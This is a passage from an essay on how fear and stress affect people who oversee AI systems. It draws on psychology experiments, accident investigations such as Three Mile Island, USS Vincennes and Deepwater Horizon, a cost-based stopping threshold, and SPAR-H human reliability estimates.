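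Among the 83 people in the analysis, those under threat concluded on weaker evidence that they were in the losing factory. Globig and colleagues used a mathematical model to test whether threatened people expected bad news from the start or gave more weight to each unwelcome item as it appeared. The results supported the second explanation.

This would correct an overseer who, when calm, is too ready to believe that all is well, but one who already weighs evidence fairly might start to see breaches that aren't there.

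There is also evidence that threat affects how people respond to good news. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* reports that the usual tendency to give good news more weight than bad faded during the pandemic and returned afterwards. In this study, it faded because people gave less weight to good news. The anxious firefighters showed a similar tendency, though it was statistically significant in only one of two analyses. An overseer who reacted this way would be slow to accept evidence that an alert was a false alarm. But a pandemic lasts for months, so its effects may differ from those of acute stress.

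An experiment described in Neuroscience News' *Stress Diminishes Our Capacity to Sense New Dangers* points in the opposite direction from Garrett and colleagues. Participants learned that some images came with electric shocks and others were safe. When a safe image later began to come with shocks, stressed participants showed a weaker bodily response to it than unstressed ones, which suggests they had not fully learned that it was now dangerous.

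The people estimating their chances of burglary saw the bad news as a clear figure on a screen, while the people watching images had to learn from experience that something had changed. An overseer may face either situation. A security report that identifies a stolen password is like the figure on the screen. A log message that has been harmless for months and now accompanies an attack is more like the images, and stress might make that change harder to notice.

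### Searching and revising

Keinan's result and the one from Garrett and colleagues are compatible. Keinan's students decided how many options to consider, while the people estimating their chances of misfortune were shown every figure. A frightened person could therefore skip evidence that takes effort to find and still respond strongly to bad news they are shown. In the invented example, this overseer would take the unissued password seriously if a colleague reported it, but might never run the search that would reveal it.

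The conveyor-belt experiment combines the two, since participants decided when they had seen enough. Under threat, they stopped sooner when the evidence pointed to an unwelcome conclusion. Keinan's experiment can't show whether fear shortens every search or mainly those that seem to be turning up bad news, because its analogies had no unwelcome answers. An experiment could settle this by letting people choose which evidence to look at and making some of the possible conclusions unwelcome.

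What counts as bad news also depends on what the overseer fears. For an overseer who is afraid of an attack, it is evidence of a breach. Someone who has just halted an expensive training run may be more afraid of blame, and would then see evidence of a false alarm as the bad news. Two people on the same call could therefore respond to the same log entry in opposite ways. None of these experiments varied participants' fear of being blamed for the judgement itself.

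### Confirmation bias under stress

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits one's beliefs, or to give it too much weight, while neglecting evidence against them. *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* describes growing evidence that this bias affects even simple perceptual choices, so an overseer doesn't need to be frightened to show it. An engineer who believes that an agent is running an approved test might search for the approval but never for signs of theft. The engineer might keep looking for another hour, but only in places that could support the original belief, whereas premature closure would mean stopping once the approval turned up.

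Few studies test whether acute stress makes people worse at checking their explanations. NASA found that researchers who study biases in judgement had not explicitly examined the effects of stress. It said that stressed pilots likely rely more on mental shortcuts, but that this was untested. *On the Interplay of Data and Cognitive Bias in Crisis Information Management* adds that little is known about confirmation bias in experienced crisis responders, and cites work in which experts deliberately looked for evidence against their own view.

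The most relevant evidence comes from five experiments on how threat affects the information people choose after making a decision. Earlier studies had produced conflicting results on whether threat increases people's preference for information that supports their decision. In these experiments, the effect depended on whether the threat was related to the decision. People who faced a terrorist threat showed a weaker preference for supporting information after an economic decision and a stronger one after a decision about terrorism.

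This is a reason to be cautious about applying the more encouraging results to AI incidents, because the threat of a speech was unrelated to the task. If the pattern holds, fear during an incident could increase confirmation bias even though an unrelated worry reduces it. However, thinking about terrorism isn't the same as going through a stressful emergency, and the experiments did not involve people who oversee machines.

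Stress doesn't seem to make people less curious. *Non-instrumental information seeking is resistant to acute stress* reports that a standard stressor did not change how much people wanted information that could reduce their uncertainty but had no practical use. If frightened overseers do check their explanations poorly, reduced curiosity is probably not the reason.

### Wrong explanations in aviation accidents

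Accident records can show how often professionals misunderstand a real emergency, but not how often fear is the reason. In NASA's study of airline accidents, pilots seem to have misread the situation more often than they chose the wrong response. Of the 212 errors, 50 (24%) involved misunderstanding or misjudging the situation, by far the largest category, while only 16 (8%) were poor decisions or choices of action.

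NASA suspects that most of the 212 errors came from stress disrupting the pilots' attention and working memory. The study can't confirm this, because it looked only at flights that ended in accidents. It has no figures for how often calm pilots misread a situation, or how often frightened pilots read one correctly and land safely. The best-known cases from other industries have the same limitation.

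### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, began early on 28 March 1979. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only whether the valve was receiving the electrical signal to open. When the light went out, the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

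Emergency pumps started automatically and added water. The operators cut the flow back because the water level was rising in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system, and they had been trained not to let the tank fill up. They believed the system held too much water when it was actually losing water, and part of the reactor core melted.

The rising level was weak evidence, because either too much water or a leak through that particular valve could cause it. The falling pressure was a better clue, since a leak would explain it and too much water would not. High temperatures in the pipe beyond the valve also pointed to a leak, but the operators had grown used to them because the valves had been leaking slightly before the accident. Nobody blocked the leak for more than two hours, until a supervisor who had just arrived suggested it.

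A presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny concluded that the operators' actions turned a minor fault into a serious accident, but it traced those actions to poor training, unclear procedures, a badly designed control room and a failure to pass on lessons from earlier incidents. More than a hundred alarms had sounded in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. The commission's main list of causes does not include stress. The operators may well have been frightened, but calm people with the same training and the same misleading light could have made the same mistake.

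### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew had only minutes to identify an aircraft that had taken off from an airfield shared by civilian and military planes. The crew considered that it might be an airliner, and one of them checked the schedule of commercial flights, but the flight had left late and the crew member found no match. A signal that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters then seemed to convince them that the aircraft was one. Crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship, while the ship's recordings showed that it was climbing.

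The Navy's investigators, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, gave stress a much larger role than the Kemeny commission had. They concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major part. They used the term "scenario fulfillment" for the way crew members seemed to fit the evidence to the attack they expected. Their conclusion is tentative because they judged the crew's behaviour after the fact, and nobody had measured the crew's stress or watched a calmer crew handle the same flight.

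The investigation found that the ship's combat system had worked as designed and recorded the altitude correctly. But the crew's large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so someone had to compare successive altitude readings. The official review recommended looking at ways to display this directly.

The operators at Three Mile Island failed to recognise a real danger, while the crew of the Vincennes saw an attack that wasn't happening. Only the Vincennes error resembles what Globig and colleagues found, since that crew reached an unwelcome conclusion on weak evidence. An aircraft taking off from a shared airfield could have been either a fighter or an airliner. A steady climb was much more likely for an airliner, and the crew could have checked for one by comparing two altitude readings taken a few seconds apart.

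## Does fear make people act too soon or wait too long?

The crew of the Vincennes fired on an airliner within minutes, while the operators at Three Mile Island let a leak run for more than two hours. Both crews had the wrong explanation, but an overseer who has the right one, or who is unsure, still has to decide when to act. Fear is commonly thought to make people either act rashly or freeze, and experiments have produced versions of both. Since either acting fast or waiting can be right, it helps to work out first when an overseer should wait.

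### The stopping threshold

Let p be the probability that the danger is real, and S the cost of a needless stop. Let M be the cost of a miss, meaning the extra harm that comes from letting a dangerous system run instead of stopping it. An overseer who stops the system pays S if there was no danger, so stopping costs (1 − p)S on average. Carrying on costs pM on average. Stopping is therefore cheaper when

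pM > (1 − p)S

Adding pS to both sides gives p(S + M) > S, so the overseer should stop when

p > S / (S + M)

If a miss does 50 times as much harm as a needless stop, the threshold for stopping is a 1/51 chance of a real incident, or about 2%. An overseer who stops at exactly that probability will stop needlessly 50 times out of 51, but will do no more harm on average than one who carries on.

Fear can move the threshold by changing how large each cost feels.

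| How the costs feel to the overseer | S | M | Stopping threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they really are | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| A needless stop feels ten times worse | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| A miss feels ten times worse | 1 | 500 | 0.2% |
| Both feel ten times worse | 10 | 500 | 2% |

The overseer in the earlier invented example found a run of failed logins and put the chance of a breach at 14%. Using the true losses, the expected loss is about 7 for carrying on and about 0.9 for stopping, so the overseer should stop. If fear of blame makes a needless stop feel ten times as bad, the threshold for stopping rises to 17% and the same overseer waits, even though they have read the evidence correctly and may feel calm. Fear of a breach lowers the threshold, and at 0.2% the overseer will stop the system at almost every alert. Nobody has measured how much fear inflates either loss, so the factor of ten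 is only an illustration.

### When a short wait is worth its cost

The formula assumes that an overseer must act now or not at all, but they can often take a few minutes to find out more. Waiting is worthwhile only if what they learn could change the decision.

In the earlier example, checking for a password that nobody gave the agent would change the estimated chance of a breach from 14% to either 72% or 3%. Both are above the 2% threshold, so the overseer should stop the run whatever the check shows, and might as well stop it first and check afterwards. An overseer with a threshold of 17% would stop the run at 72% but not at 3%, and so would see a reason to wait for the check. Fear of blame can therefore make people wait for information they don't need.

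A better check could justify waiting. Suppose that calling the team running the agent would identify 99% of breaches and wrongly flag only 5% of harmless runs. The 2,200 runs with failed logins include 300 breaches, so the overseer would stop 95 harmless runs and miss three breaches. If a missed breach counts as 50 needless stops, the total harm equals 245 needless stops. Stopping every run would mean 1,900 needless stops, so the call avoids harm equal to 1,655. But the breaches continue during the call. If each minute of a breach does as much harm as one needless stop, the call is worth making only if it takes less than about five and a half minutes.

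### Freezing

Roelofs (2017), in *Freeze for action*, argues that freezing prepares an animal to act, even though it sounds like a clear case of waiting too long. An animal that notices a distant predator stops moving. Its heart slows and its muscles stay tense while part of the midbrain suppresses movement. Once that suppression ends, the animal can fight or flee immediately. Roelofs distinguishes freezing from tonic immobility, or playing dead, which tends to occur after the predator has made contact.

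People freeze too, though less visibly. Researchers measure it with a platform that records how much a standing participant sways. In an experiment by Gladwin and colleagues, which Roelofs describes, participants watched a figure on a screen who was about to draw either a gun or a phone. Some of the time they were armed and could shoot, and the rest of the time they could do nothing to prevent an electric shock. They froze more when they were armed, which suggests that freezing is preparation rather than helplessness.

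Hashemi, Gladwin and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Dynamics of Shooting Decisions and the Switch from Freeze to Fight*, scanned the brains of 22 civilians and 54 police recruits during a similar task. Participants with stronger midbrain activity while they waited under threat were faster to shoot when shooting was correct. The correlation between this activity and response time was −0.43 in the civilians and −0.37 in the recruits. Brain scans can't locate such a small region precisely, and a correlation doesn't prove that freezing caused the faster shots.

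Freezing can still do harm. Roelofs reports that people under threat of shock got better at seeing coarse visual patterns and worse at seeing fine detail, which an overseer needs when reading logs. *Approach-Avoidance Decisions Under Threat* cites animal experiments in which freezing interfered with active escape, because the animal has to stop freezing before it can do anything else. *Freezing of gaze during action preparation under threat imminence* suggests that immobility may reflect something different, perhaps resignation, when people cannot escape. An overseer without a working stop button would be in that position.

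Freezing in these experiments lasts for seconds. Roelofs describes a Dutch police officer who was attacked by a man with a knife in 2007, froze for a moment and then shot the attacker. Long paralysis seems to be uncommon even in extreme danger. *Stress-Activity Mapping* (Baldwin, Bennell and colleagues, 2019) cites a survey of 157 police officers who had recently been involved in a shooting. About 7% reported temporary paralysis, while 74% said they had acted with little or no conscious thought. The survey relied on memory and included only incidents that ended in gunfire, so it would have missed officers who froze and never fired. Even so, freezing is unlikely to be the reason an overseer does nothing for an hour.

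### Holding back under threat

Other experiments suggest that threat also slows people's actions in ways unrelated to standing still. Mkrtchian, Roiser and Robinson (2017), in *Threat of Shock and Aversive Inhibition*, tested 62 healthy people under threat of shocks that did not depend on their actions. In one task, they pressed a key for a common symbol and held back for a rare one. Under threat, they correctly held back about six percentage points more often and pressed about four milliseconds more slowly.

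In another task, participants pressed or held back to win points or to avoid losing them. Threat slowed them only when they needed to press to avoid a loss. This condition is the closest to an overseer's situation, since shutting down a system means acting to prevent harm. But the slowing was too slight to account for minutes of delay, and threat did not change which choices people made.

These results seem to conflict with the trial by Weckesser and colleagues, in which men became worse at cancelling a response after ice water and mental arithmetic. Both findings could be right, because Mkrtchian and colleagues measured performance during the threat and Weckesser and colleagues measured it afterwards.

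Stress may also make it harder to learn when action is needed. In *Acute stress selectively impairs learning to act*, de Berker, Tirole and colleagues (2016) gave 30 people the cold pressor test, which uses ice-cold water, while someone watched. Another 30 used room-temperature water. Participants then had to learn by trial and error whether to press or hold back for each symbol they saw. The correct response brought the better result 80% of the time.

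| What participants had to learn | Stressed people who learned it | Unstressed people who learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Press to win money | 26 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Press to avoid losing money | 25 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Hold back to win money | 19 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Hold back to avoid losing money | 26 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

De Berker and colleagues conclude that stressed participants had difficulty learning which symbols called for action. They reject the view that stress made people passive, since stressed participants who should have held back pressed just as often as unstressed ones. If the result carries over, a frightened overseer would have more trouble with a new kind of AI behaviour, where nobody has yet learned which signs call for a shutdown, than with a familiar one. However, the difference amounts to only four people in one of the pressing conditions and five in the other, and overseers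 seldom get dozens of attempts with feedback.

Some people may be more prone to holding back than others. *Modeling Avoidance in Mood and Anxiety Disorders Using Reinforcement Learning* (Mkrtchian, Aylward and colleagues, 2017) compared 58 healthy people with 43 who had mood or anxiety disorders, and estimated how strongly each person tended to withhold action when a loss was possible. Under threat of shock, this tendency was stronger in the people with disorders, but the researchers found no clear difference between the groups when there was no threat. These results are a poor basis for choosing staff, because the two groups overlapped and the task was a simple computer game.

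In *The Cognitive Architecture of Anxiety-Like Behavioral Inhibition* (Bach, 2016), people collected tokens in a game while a virtual predator might catch them. They adjusted how much they held back according to what had happened to them before, so holding back is not a pure reflex. Changing the consequences of stopping a system could therefore change how readily overseers stop it, even when they are afraid.

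### Decision inertia

Delays of minutes or hours probably come more from deliberation than from reflexes. In 2015 the psychologists Laurence Alison, Nicola Power and colleagues published a study of decision inertia, in which people keep deliberating without acting because every option looks bad. They observed a two-day simulation of a disaster in Britain, with 194 participants from 14 agencies, including the police, fire and ambulance services and the military. They analysed who communicated with whom and about what, and five experts identified the critical turning points.

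Agencies communicated less with each other when a decision had no deadline, involved several agencies and lacked a shared overall goal. They put off the decision while they turned to their own colleagues and kept seeking information that added nothing. In later interviews, Power and Alison found that emergency commanders struggled with choices when they could foresee bad consequences from both acting and not acting.

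An overseer might delay in the same way, by asking for one more log, then another team's opinion, then a meeting. Each request sounds responsible, but if no possible answer would move the estimate across the stopping threshold, the overseer is only putting off the decision.

The exercise can't show that fear causes inertia, because nobody compared frightened commanders with calm ones facing the same disaster, and poor coordination among 14 agencies could delay a decision even if nobody were afraid. The exercise does suggest that more time won't necessarily help, since the delays arose when nothing forced a decision.

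### Shooting decisions

The best evidence that threat makes people act too soon comes from shooting experiments. Shooting someone who holds a phone is like stopping an AI system needlessly, and not shooting someone who holds a gun is like failing to stop a system that should be stopped.

In the experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, participants faced one opponent who signalled safety and another who signalled that a wrong or late response would bring a shock. Under threat of shock, both civilians and recruits fired faster and more accurately at an opponent who drew a gun, but the recruits also fired more often at one who drew a phone. The civilians showed no clear increase in that error, perhaps because there were only 22 of them. Threat seems to have lowered the recruits' threshold for firing.

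Koppold, Ehlers and colleagues (2026) recruited 235 people for a larger version and found a worse trade-off (*How Temporal Predictability of Threat and Action Preparation Affect Defensive Freezing Responses*).

| What the opponent drew | Correct response | Accuracy without risk of shock | Accuracy with risk of shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun | Shoot | 88% | 85% |
| Phone | Hold fire | 97% | 84% |

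Under threat, participants wrongly fired at an opponent holding a phone about 16% of the time, up from 3%, and responded only about a hundredth of a second faster. They also did slightly worse when the opponent had a gun. A lower threshold for firing would, on its own, have reduced those errors, so threat probably also made it harder to respond correctly. The same people had swayed less while they waited under threat, so a person can freeze and then act too hastily within seconds.

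Experiments with serving police officers suggest why fear can make people act too soon. *Shoot or don't shoot?* (2012) reports that anxious officers were more inclined to fire, although they looked at the scene in much the same way as when they were calm. The researchers concluded that the officers were relying more on what they expected to see. In *Effects of threat on police officers' shooting behavior* (2012), officers under high threat fired earlier at an approaching suspect, but their judgements of the suspect's distance did not change. They apparently treated the same distance as more dangerous.

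Soldiers in a similar test did not become more inclined to shoot when they risked a shock. Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, put 79 male soldiers in a virtual environment where they had to tell enemies from friends by their camouflage. For each mistake, a belt shocked them in one session and vibrated harmlessly in the other. The risk of shock affected how long the soldiers took to decide and how confident they felt, but did not make them less accurate. The shocks raised bodily arousal without making the soldiers report more anxiety, so this was a weak test of fear.

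Some officers wait too long instead. *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, a study of gaze training for police cadets, cites research on Norwegian officers, who tended to hold fire in real confrontations until a threat became an actual attack. It also cites an experiment showing that officers who wait for certainty will usually respond too late. Suspects with a gun pointed at the ground took an average of 360 milliseconds to raise it and fire, while officers who were already aiming took 380 milliseconds to fire back.

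All this applies only partly to AI oversight. Nobody can take back a shot, but an overseer who pauses a system by mistake can usually restart it, so acting too soon does less harm. It is more dangerous when the overseer does something irreversible, such as wiping a machine that holds the only record of what an agent did.

### Time pressure and impatience

Many emergencies combine fear with a shortage of time, and time pressure on its own makes people search less and decide on less evidence. This can be sensible when harm is growing by the minute, because more evidence is worth less if it means waiting. Time pressure can also make people more cautious. In 1981 the psychologists Hasida Ben Zur and Shlomo Breznitz gave people 8, 16 or 32 seconds to choose between gambles. Those with the least time chose less risky gambles and spent more of their time looking at what they could lose. An overseer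 in a hurry might also focus on losses, but whether they then stop the AI's run depends on whether they are focused on the possible breach or on the loss from cancelling the run.

Another possible reason for haste is that stress makes people impatient. Psychologists study impatience by offering a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. They often describe people's answers with the formula

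V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the amount of the later reward, D is the delay, V is what the reward seems worth now, and k measures impatience. With a k of 1 per month, €40 in a month seems worth €20 today. With a k of 0.1, it seems worth about €36.

*No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* combined 14 results from 11 experiments and found no overall effect of acute stress on choices between a smaller sum sooner and a larger sum later. The standardised difference was −0.18, with a 95% interval from −0.57 to 0.20. Neither the type of stressor nor whether participants received real money made a difference. A 2014 meta-analysis had linked stress to greater impatience, but most of its studies did not compare people put under stress with people who weren't.

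The result counts against the idea that stress makes people choose whatever is available soonest, but the interval is wide enough to include a moderate effect. The analysis also excluded threat-of-shock experiments and covered only choices made after a stressor, so it has little bearing on decisions made during a frightening event. A person can also be patient about money but rush to get an unpleasant decision over with.

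### The preference for doing something

People sometimes act because doing nothing would look worse. In 2007 Michael Bar-Eli and colleagues analysed 286 penalty kicks in top-level football. Goalkeepers jumped left or right 94% of the time, although they saved about 13% of kicks when they jumped and a third when they stayed in the centre. The researchers called this action bias. Because goalkeepers are expected to jump, letting in a goal feels worse to them if they stood still than if they jumped.

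The goalkeepers stayed put only 18 times, so the one-third save rate is based on just six saves. Kickers would also aim away from the centre if goalkeepers stayed there more often. Nobody measured fear, although facing a penalty in front of a large crowd presumably causes some.

In other situations, people feel worse about harm they cause by acting than about harm they allow. Which feels worse seems to depend on what others regard as normal. An engineer may dread being the person who stopped a run at a company where runs normally continue, but dread being the person who let one continue at a company that pauses after every serious alert. Action bias could therefore cause needless stops at the second company and be almost absent at the first.

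### Which conditions lead to which error

The experiments differ in whether people could prevent the shock by acting. In the shooting tasks, a fast and correct response prevented a shock, and threat made people faster. In the experiments where shocks came regardless of what people did, threat made them hold back.

*Threat of shock promotes passive avoidance, but not active avoidance* (Binti Affandi, Pike and Robinson, 2021) suggests that results may conflict because acting is worth the energy only when it can reduce the threat. Its 59 participants learned either to press a key or to lift a finger from it, under threat of shocks they couldn't prevent. When learning to press, they were right 40% of the time if they had to avoid a loss and 49% if they could win. Threat produced no such gap when they were learning to lift a finger. In an earlier experiment by Gorka and colleagues, lifting a finger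 could prevent the shock, and threat made people do it more.

| Condition | Likely error | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Acting can end the threat, and there are only moments to decide | Acting too soon | Fairly good for shooting, though soldiers showed no bias |
| The threat continues whatever the person does | Acting too late | Several experiments, but with very small delays |
| The person hasn't yet learned which signs call for action | Failing to act | One experiment with 60 people |
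| Every option looks bad and there is no deadline | Waiting too long | Observations and interviews, with no calm comparison group |
| Others expect action | Acting needlessly | Penalty kicks, with no measure of fear |

No experiment has varied all these conditions together, and the shooting tasks also differ from the others in using guns and half-second deadlines. If the pattern holds, though, fear of what the system is doing should encourage an overseer to stop it, because stopping it could end that fear. Fear of blame should encourage delay, since stopping the system can't relieve it and may bring on the blame. In an incident that starts with a frightening discovery and continues through hours of meetings, an overseer could therefore act too soon at first and wait too long later.

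### The delay on the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was finishing work on the Macondo oil well in the Gulf of Mexico when oil and gas began to rise from the well. Drilling mud started pouring onto the rig floor shortly after 9:40 p.m., and the first explosion came at about 9:49. Eleven people died. The rig had an emergency disconnect system that could cut the drill pipe, seal the well and release the rig. A crew member pressed its button at about 9:56.

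Before the explosion, the crew closed other valves on the well and sent the flow through a device that separates gas from mud, which could not handle so much. The presidential commission on the spill concluded that they should have sent the flow overboard and, in the circumstances, should also have used the blades that cut the pipe and seal the well. It considered three explanations. The crew may not have realised how serious the situation was, though the commission thought this unlikely given the amount of mud. They also had only six to eight minutes to act and, perhaps most importantly, had not been trained adequately for such an emergency. The commission did not name fear as the cause.

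After the explosion, the subsea supervisor, Chris Pleasant, went to the bridge to disconnect the rig. By Pleasant's account, the captain told him to calm down and said they were not disconnecting. The installation manager was in charge while the rig was attached to the well, but the captain was supposed to take over in an emergency. The Coast Guard's investigation found that this handover did not happen immediately, that the captain asked the manager for permission to disconnect, and that the confusion may have affected the decision. Rules that settle beforehand when to disconnect and who may give the order matter as much for AI systems.

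The stopping threshold can't explain this delay by itself. A needless disconnection would have been expensive, but by 9:49 the rig was on fire and the danger was clear. Even someone who gave that expense ten times its normal weight should have disconnected. Uncertainty about authority fits the last seven minutes better, and lack of training fits the minutes before the explosion.

The effect of the delay is also unclear. The disconnect failed when Pleasant pressed the button, probably because the explosions had already damaged the cables to the equipment on the seabed. The US Chemical Safety Board later concluded that an automatic backup had probably closed the blades that night, but that they could not seal the well because the drill pipe had buckled. Pressing the button a few minutes earlier might have saved the rig, or the blades might have failed in the same way.

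## How much more often do operators err in emergencies, and does training help?

Better training might have helped the Deepwater Horizon crew, but accident reports can't show how much training helps or how much worse people perform in emergencies, because they leave out the crews who coped. Nuclear engineers have estimated how often operators err in emergencies anyway, because they need those figures to calculate the risk of a meltdown. Their estimates look precise but are based on little evidence.

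Engineers use human reliability analysis, which assigns each of an operator's tasks an error probability, the fraction of attempts that people get wrong. An analyst breaks an emergency down into tasks, such as noticing an alarm, finding its cause and closing a valve, and combines their error probabilities with the chances that equipment will fail. Routine slips happen often enough to count, but severe reactor accidents are so rare that analysts have to estimate how people would perform in one.

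### Where the stress figures come from

The Reactor Safety Study, which the US government published in 1975, was the first full attempt to calculate the risk of reactor accidents. Its analysts relied mostly on judgement to estimate how often operators would err after a major loss of cooling water. They assumed that an operator would almost certainly fail to act correctly in the first minute, and put the chance of error at 90% after five minutes, 10% after half an hour and 1% after several hours.

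In one worked case, three operators had two minutes after an alarm to open a pair of valves. The analysts gave each operator a 10% chance of failing to act and multiplied the three probabilities, which gave a one-in-a-thousand chance that nobody would act. This calculation is correct only if the operators fail independently, but the operators at Three Mile Island four years later had the same training and were looking at the same misleading light. The study did allow for linked errors in other tasks, such as one technician calibrating several instruments in a row.

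The draft *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) gave analysts a fuller set of error probabilities. The final version, published in 1983, put the chance of a wrong diagnosis under extreme stress at 25%. For step-by-step actions, it multiplied the usual error rate by five for skilled operators and by ten for novices. Swain and Guttmann drew partly on military studies of aircrew emergencies and of recruits in staged dangers. They acknowledged that performance under extreme stress varies widely and that data were scarce because such research is difficult and raises ethical problems.

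Many US analysts now use a simpler method called SPAR-H, which the Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The analyst starts with a 1% chance of error for diagnosis, which covers all the thinking up to the decision to act, and 0.1% for carrying out the action, then multiplies these rates by factors for conditions such as stress, complexity and experience. Boring and Blackman (2007) traced each figure to its source in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*.

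| SPAR-H figure for diagnosis | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Base chance of error | 0.01 | The handbook's figure for a control-room diagnosis within 30 minutes |
| Extreme stress | ×5 | The handbook's figure for skilled operators following written steps |
| High complexity | ×5 | A curve fitted to the handbook's figures for several alarms at once |
| Low experience | ×10 | Expert judgement (the closest handbook figure was ×2) |

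None of these figures comes from counting the errors of frightened people trying to work out what had gone wrong. The stress multiplier was meant for following steps, but SPAR-H also applies it to diagnosis. As a result, SPAR-H puts the chance of a wrong diagnosis under extreme stress at 5%, a fifth of the handbook's 25%. Boring and Blackman defend the lower figure as a balance between giving operators credit and acknowledging the risk. That may be reasonable, but it leaves two standard methods, one derived from the other, with estimates that differ by a factor of five.

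### A worked example

Suppose an engineer who is new to the job faces a complicated AI incident under extreme stress. The multipliers are 5 for stress, 5 for complexity and 10 for low experience, which makes 250. Multiplying the base rate of 0.01 by 250 gives 2.5, which can't be a probability. SPAR-H therefore has a correction formula:

p = bC / (b(C − 1) + 1)

Here b is the base rate, C is the combined multiplier and p is the corrected chance of error. The formula multiplies the odds of an error instead of its probability, as the overseer in the earlier example did with the odds of a breach. The base odds are 1 to 99, and multiplying them by 250 gives 250 to 99, a probability of about 72%.

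| What the analyst counts | Combined multiplier | Chance of a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 1 | 1% |
| Low experience | 10 | 9% |
| Low experience and high complexity | 50 | 34% |
| The same, with high stress (×2) | 100 | 50% |
| The same, with extreme stress (×5) | 250 | 72% |

Extreme stress seems to double the chance of error, from 34% to 72%. But the SPAR-H worksheets require the correction only when at least three factors make performance worse. Without stress, only two do, so an analyst following the worksheets would skip the correction and multiply 0.01 by 50 to get 50%. Part of the apparent effect of stress therefore depends on when the analyst applies the correction.

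The result also depends on the edition. In the 1995 version, stress, complexity and workload formed a single factor with a maximum multiplier of 5, except when there was too little time to succeed. In 1999 the developers split that factor into three by reassigning figures from the handbook, without measuring anyone under stress. The same engineer would have had a combined multiplier of 50 in the 1995 version and 250 in the 1999 one.

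Analysts can easily count one problem twice. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, warn that stress often results from complexity, poor training or lack of time, and that analysts should penalise operators only once for the same influence. If the engineer is stressed only because the incident is complicated and unfamiliar, the analyst should drop the stress multiplier. If the incident also seems complicated only because the engineer is new, the analyst should drop the complexity multiplier too, which lowers the estimate to 9%. Two careful analysts could therefore give the same engineer estimates of 9% and 72%.

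Whaley and colleagues reserve the high and extreme stress levels mainly for situations outside operators' training or experience. They count a threat to self-esteem or professional status as a source of extreme stress, so fear of blame would qualify. They add that people handle stress differently and have succeeded in very stressful emergencies.

The 72% illustrates the method and is not a forecast for people who oversee AI. The base rate describes licensed operators who know their plant and have written procedures, and nobody has measured an equivalent rate for AI overseers. If that rate were 10%, the same formula would give 85% without the stress multiplier and 97% with it. If it were 0.1%, the formula would give 5% and 20%. The SPAR-H documentation also acknowledges that the factors may not multiply, and the regulator later paid the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to evaluate the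 technical basis for how a newer method combines them.

### Error rates in simulators

Nuclear operators regularly take examinations in a simulated control room, where examiners record whether operators complete the tasks that matter most for safety. In one collection of US examination reports, operators failed 45 of 4,071 such tasks, or 1.1%. That is close to the SPAR-H base rate for a diagnosis and far below the handbook's 25% for extreme stress.

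The operators may well have been nervous. *Overcoming the effects of acute stress through good teamwork practices* describes a study by Desaulniers, which found that the examinations operators take to keep their licences caused undue stress through repeated changes to the process, inconsistent use of the guidelines and some grading practices. An examination is therefore a fair test of how operators perform when they fear being judged, but a poor test of how they perform when they fear the event itself, because a simulated accident puts nobody in danger. Operators also practise for these examinations, while an AI incident may be unlike anything the overseer has rehearsed.

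Simulators can also show the effect of confusing evidence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and partners in several countries, including the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, tested how well different methods of human reliability analysis predict what crews do. In one pair of scenarios, 14 crews had to find and isolate a steam generator with a ruptured tube. One crew exceeded the time limit in the straightforward version, compared with seven when a second fault hid the usual signs of a rupture.

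Failures rose from 7% to 50% in the harder version, although the crews were in no more danger. That version may also have been more stressful, but the obvious difference was that the evidence was harder to read. The percentages are rough because there were only 14 crews.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since gathered error data from simulators, working plants, other industries and laboratory experiments for its newer methods. The collection still includes expert judgement, so the problem Swain and Guttmann faced remains.

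Researchers can study stress more directly in simulated medical emergencies, where they can ask each person how stressed they felt and time what they did. In *Impact of a stress coping strategy on perceived stress levels and performance*, Hunziker, Pagani and colleagues (2013) put 124 Swiss medical students through a simulated cardiac arrest. Each student was alone with a computer-controlled manikin and a nurse who helped only when asked. Two minutes after the student began asking about symptoms, the simulated patient passed out.

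On average, the students took 43 seconds to begin treatment and spent 55 of the first 120 seconds on chest compressions and electric shocks. Those who reported more stress spent less time on these treatments, but the correlation was only −0.18, so differences in stress could account for about 3% of the variation in that time. Stress may not have caused even that link, because students who were struggling had good reason to feel stressed, and they rated their stress afterward. Everyone faced the same emergency, so the study can't show how much better calm students would have done.

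These results don't support a single multiplier for how much fear raises error rates. They suggest that stress may have a modest effect on trained people in a familiar kind of emergency, and that confusing evidence can cause many failures even when fear contributes little.

### How experts recognise a situation

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult decisions. In about four out of five of these decisions, the commanders recognised the fire as a familiar type and thought of one suitable action, rather than comparing options as the interviewers had expected.

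In Klein's account, an expert who recognises a situation knows which cues to watch, what should happen next and which action usually works. The expert then imagines carrying out that action. If it seems likely to fail, they adjust it or move on to another, and they take the first one that seems good enough. If events don't go as expected, they reassess the situation. This would help under stress, because the expert doesn't have to keep several options in mind at once. However, the evidence comes from people's memories of their own decisions, and commanders may remember a decision as more obvious than it was.

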